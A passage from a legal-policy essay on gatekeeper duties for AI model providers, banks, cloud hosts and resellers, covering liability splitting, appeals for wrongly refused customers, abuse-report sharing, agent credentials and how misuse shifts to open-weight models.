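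The study cannot show how auditors and underwriters would behave without the law, because all the IPOs took place under it. Its results also do not extend to every kind of securities case. *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions* cites research showing that auditors continued to pay significant amounts in shareholder lawsuits generally. Courts are also still defining the limits of the 1933 rules. In November 2025 a federal appeals court held that an auditor was not strictly liable for alleged misstatements in a client's IPO, according to *9th Circ. Ruling Clarifies Auditor Liability For IPO Errors* (Rissier, Papay and Hacker, 2025).

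Lawmakers should therefore not assume that a severe statutory penalty will cost a gatekeeper much. A model API provider could require its business customers to cover any penalty it pays for their misuse. That promise would be worthless from the flat scammer but not from a large company. Such an agreement would put the cost on the operator, who should usually bear it, but it would also give the provider less reason to check large customers. Providers should therefore be allowed to pass on penalties, except fines for failing to carry out checks.

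The study also supports regular inspections over rare but enormous lawsuits. If lawyers' advice keeps underwriters careful, a clear list of required measures could keep AI companies careful too, because their lawyers could give them specific advice. Inspectors would still need to check that the companies follow that advice.

### Safeguards for customers wrongly refused

A customer who loses access to a gatekeeper may suffer as much as if a regulator had closed her business, but she usually has fewer rights. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how US agencies require BP to audit the companies that operate its offshore oil platforms, and require American Express to monitor debt collectors and call centres for deception. He warns that this kind of enforcement lacks transparency and public involvement, and that courts are unlikely to overturn it. But he sees an advantage in using large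 firms, because agencies already regulate them and can supervise how they use their power.

A refused customer should first get a reason that is specific enough to answer. The owner of the repair shop can do little if a provider tells her only that she broke its usage policy, but if it tells her that her agent ordered four thousand brake pads in one night, she can explain the mistake and set a spending limit. Hamdani favours immediate notice partly because it lets a customer supply information that the provider lacks. When a warning would help a suspected criminal, the provider could delay its explanation for a short, fixed period and record why.

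She should then be able to appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. The deadline for answering the appeal should depend on what she has lost. A customer whose server is offline needs an answer the same day, while someone who wants access to a new hacking tool can wait longer. If the provider rejects the appeal, an independent body should be able to review the case and order the provider to restore her account. Her files should remain available to her throughout, unless returning them would cause harm.

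Compensating honest customers who are refused would address incentive divergence more directly. If the provider in the first example owed each of them $200, a mistaken refusal would cost it about $220, the same as it costs society. Even with a $100,000 penalty for misuse, the provider would refuse customers at about the right threshold. As Hamdani notes, Section 230 and the DMCA do nearly the opposite by protecting companies that remove too much.

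Full compensation would be hard to administer, because a fraudster whom the provider stops in time has not yet harmed anyone and could claim to be honest. A more practical rule would require the provider to refund fees and pay a modest fixed sum if it loses an appeal and had no reasonable basis for the refusal. A safe harbour should not protect the provider from that payment.

Appeals miss people who give up or never learn why an application failed, so a regulator should also audit refusals. Auditors could review a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and submit test applications from honest small businesses. They should check whether the provider refuses some groups, such as foreign customers or independent security researchers, more often than the evidence justifies. The regulator should choose the auditors, so that a provider cannot replace one who finds too many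 mistakes.

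## Dividing duties among gatekeepers and handling misuse that moves

A penalty that works for a single gatekeeper can fail when several firms serve the same operator, because each may leave the checking to the others. If one firm refuses an operator, the operator can also move to another with weaker checks.

### When one firm's check depends on another's

Legal scholars long assumed that a transaction had one gatekeeper, or that each of several could stop a fraud alone. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) argued that the gatekeepers on a business deal often depend on one another. When a company first sells shares to the public, lawyers investigate its legal affairs and auditors examine its accounts. Huang explains that where their work overlaps, each is tempted to do less and rely on the other. Tuch later pointed out that there can also be gaps, because gatekeepers may suspect nothing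 until they pool what they know.

Suppose a model API provider and a bank both serve the operators of 100 scams like the flat scam. If each firm can detect 40% of the scams and their mistakes are unrelated, the provider stops 40 and the bank stops 24 of the remaining 60, for a total of 64. If either firm could detect every scam alone, a second check would only add cost, and the law should give the duty to whichever firm can do it more cheaply.

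The firms may instead each hold half the evidence. A customer tells the provider that he runs a letting agency but tells the bank that he is a photographer. The bank sees him receive deposits from strangers, which might be for wedding bookings. Neither firm has good grounds to act until it learns what the other knows.

### Shared and separate liability

Tuch compares gatekeepers to joint tortfeasors, people whose separate wrongs contribute to the same injury. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any of them, and whoever pays can reclaim the others' shares. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. *Attribution of Liability* (Faure, 2016) gives the example of a firm that is 80% responsible for a $3,000 loss, pays the victim in full, and reclaims $600 from the other firm. Most US states now limit many defendants to their own share, though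 the rules vary widely.

If both firms can pay, the final split is the same under either rule. Joint liability is easier for a tenant who has lost $900, because she needs to sue only one firm. It also gives each firm a reason to check that the other is careful, but Faure warns that this monitoring may cost too much when many firms are involved.

Whether a careful firm still has to pay matters more. Suppose a fraud would cause $10,000 of harm, and stopping it requires two firms to each run a $3,000 check. Under strict liability, the firms split the cost of the harm equally, even if one of them checked. Under negligence, a firm that checks owes nothing. If only one firm fails to check, it pays for all the harm, and if both fail, they share the cost.

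| Rule and provider's choice | Provider's cost if the bank checks | Provider's cost if the bank does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, provider checks | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Strict liability, provider does nothing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Negligence, provider checks | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Negligence, provider does nothing | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Under strict liability, checking saves the provider money only if it expects the bank to check too. The bank is in the same position, so it may be that neither checks. Under negligence, checking saves the provider money whatever the bank does. This agrees with Faure's conclusion that splitting the cost can weaken care under strict liability but not under negligence, if courts set the right standard of care.

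Splitting liability can also discourage a firm that could stop the fraud alone. If a $6,000 check would prevent $10,000 of harm, society gains $4,000 from it, but a firm that owes only half the harm saves just $5,000 and will not run it. Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, notes that scholars have generally condemned this "dilution of liability", but argues that it can sometimes benefit society. Splitting liability among gatekeepers might help where full liability would make them refuse too many honest customers.

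The flat scammer will probably have vanished or spent the money, so under joint liability the provider and the bank would have to cover his share as well as their own. Faure finds that this may lead the remaining firms to cut back or abandon a useful activity rather than take more care. A model API provider could respond by dropping its small customers.

Lawmakers should therefore generally make each gatekeeper liable only for its own failures. The main exception should be a firm that ignores a specific, well-supported warning from another firm. Once the bank has told the provider about the deposits, the provider has both firms' evidence and should be liable for all the losses its inaction allows.

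### What the firms should tell one another

Tuch suggested encouraging gatekeepers on the same transaction to collaborate with each other and with regulators. But Huang points out that once a bank has met its legal duty by filing reports, it has no further reason to share information with other banks, even if sharing would reduce crime. The law should therefore make answering another firm's warning part of the duty.

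The firms first need a way to refer to the same agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed digital credential that identifies the agent, lists what it may do and links it to the person who authorised it. The credential extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that, for example, let an app read someone's calendar with their permission. A website the agent visits can verify the credential and reject any action outside the listed permissions. This could also work for an agent that runs on its owner's computer.

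Today, websites often block bots by the developer's name, which shuts out every customer of that developer. A credential linking each agent to a responsible person would let a site block a single agent and report it to other sites. But that link is only as reliable as the identity behind it, and South and colleagues would allow an identity as simple as an email account. A site that needs to find the person after a large loss would have to ask for stronger proof of identity.

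Credentials mainly make honest agents easier to recognise, as do the "know your agent" schemes for payments. Firms need abuse reports to find the dishonest ones. A useful report would give the time of the incident, the evidence and any known identifiers, such as a phone number or an internet address. In the flat scam, the victim's bank could send the provider the text of the messages she received, and the provider could search its logs for them. The provider should then have to reply with what it found and did.

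Every large provider and host should also have a contact point for urgent shutdowns, staffed day and night. OpenAI and Hugging Face spent several days investigating the same attack without knowing it was the same one, and a shared channel might have shortened that. The channel would attract abuse, since an extortionist could threaten to have an honest company's agent switched off. Firms should therefore verify senders in advance and, at first, pause the agent only for a short, fixed period. Even a pause can do damage if the agent is halfway through moving a company's files, so staff should be able to let it reach a safe stopping point first.

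### Privacy and competition

Monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users far more than monitoring how companies train models. Ansari adds that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Sharing this data between firms would extend the intrusion, because a bank could learn what its customers had written to a chatbot. Firms can avoid much of this by answering narrow questions instead of sharing conversations. For example, a bank could ask the model provider whether any account sent a particular message, and the provider could answer yes or no.

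Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. Huang describes a father who sent a doctor a photograph of his naked son for medical advice. Google classified the photograph as child abuse and closed his account, and he lost access to his photographs, emails and phone number. If his bank and other services had acted on Google's conclusion without checking it, he could have lost those accounts too. Firms should share evidence and make their own decisions, and a firm that discovers its warning was wrong should have to tell everyone who received it.

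Sharing warnings could harm competition if a group of large firms used them to shut out a rival or kept them from smaller companies. A regulator could reduce both risks by limiting the exchange to listed crimes, opening it to small firms on equal terms and auditing who gets refused.

Keeping warnings private has drawbacks too. Huang notes that a refused wrongdoer can try another gatekeeper, which then pays to repeat the check and may reach a different answer. If each provider catches 90% of scammers and the providers' mistakes are unrelated, a scammer who applies to ten providers has a 65% chance of being accepted by at least one.

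Competition can also make checks too strict. In one of Huang's examples, two auditors compete for clients, half of them fraudulent. For each pair of clients, one honest and one fraudulent, stricter checks would prevent another $200 of harm but cost the auditor and the clients $220 more. An auditor can still gain by adopting them, because fraudsters then prefer its competitor and the auditor can charge honest clients less. The competitor then has to adopt them too. A safe harbour that listed the same checks for every provider would weaken this pressure, because a provider that had done those checks would gain little by driving scammers to a competitor.

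### How far open-weight models trail

If every commercial provider refuses an operator, the operator can still download an open-weight model. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch measured the gap at eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

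The gap in hacking ability appears to be somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. An earlier assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

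Open-weight models have other attractions for criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. The Decoder reports that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones.

Gatekeeping can still help even if governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users, a view that Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributes to Western cybersecurity agencies and shares. A delay of half a year gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the better model first, but they benefit only if the fixes reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received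 them.

The delay hardly matters for fraud. A model from last year can write a polite message about a flat, so the rental scammer would lose little by switching.

### Rented chips, foreign hosts and resellers

When an operator runs a downloaded model on rented chips, no model API provider can screen the requests, log them or close the account. A bank may still stop a payment, and a website may still block the agent, but neither can stop the model from running. The cloud host can, so it is the main remaining technical gatekeeper.

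Ansari explains that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. He also cites an argument that restricting open-weight models without governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Both points support duties on hosts, but perhaps only for a time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year, so an operator who can wait that long may not need a host.

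A host abroad may ignore complaints and foreign courts. Ansari notes that agreements between countries could create shared certification bodies and mutual recognition, which no country can establish alone. Such an agreement could require hosts in each member country to answer shutdown requests from the others. Criminals could still use hosts in non-member countries, so banks and destination websites would still need their own defences.

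Resellers cause a different problem, because the provider sees one large customer where there may be thousands of small ones. A reseller should have to label each customer's requests with a permanent code that doesn't include the customer's name. The provider could then suspend one scammer without cutting off the reseller's other customers, and investigators could ask the reseller who the scammer was.

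Separate liability should have a second exception. If the reseller has few assets, the provider should share liability for the reseller's failures. A provider with thirty resellers can inspect them all and drop the careless ones, so the mutual monitoring that Faure describes is realistic here.

### How much harm remains after misuse moves

Suppose 100 harmful operations each do one unit of harm, and a new duty on model API providers stops 80 of them. Half of those 80 move to another service, where each does 60% of its former harm.

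- Operations the duty never stopped: 20 × 1 = 20
- Operations that moved: 40 × 0.6 = 24

The remaining harm is 44 units, so total harm has fallen by 56%, although the providers stopped 80% of the operations. In general, if s is the share stopped, m the share of those that move and h the harm each then does as a fraction of its former harm, the reduction is:

s × (1 − m × h)

The table keeps s at 80% and varies the other two numbers, all of which are hypothetical.

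| Situation | Share that moves | Harm each then does | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 60% | Falls by 56% |
| The replacement is much weaker | 50% | 30% | Falls by 68% |
| Nearly everyone moves | 90% | 60% | Falls by 37% |
| Nearly everyone moves, and the replacement works just as well | 90% | 100% | Falls by 8% |
| Nearly everyone moves, and each then does more harm | 90% | 120% | Rises by 6% |

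Hacking that needs the newest model should be closest to the second row, at least until open-weight models catch up. The flat scam is closer to the fourth. The last row is possible if operators move to a cheaper model that never refuses and use it to run more attacks than before. But if only half of the operators moved, each of those would have to do more than twice as much harm as before for the duty to make matters worse.

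In the starting example, a second duty on cloud hosts would prevent another 12 units of harm if it stopped half of the 40 operations that moved. Raising the providers' success rate from 80% to 90% would prevent only seven. If the two measures cost about the same, including the cost to honest customers, lawmakers should extend the duty to hosts before they demand near-perfect screening from providers.

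A provider could truthfully report stopping 80% of harmful operations in every row of the table, including the last. Regulators should therefore measure victims' losses as well as closed accounts, and use abuse reports to find out where refused operators go next.
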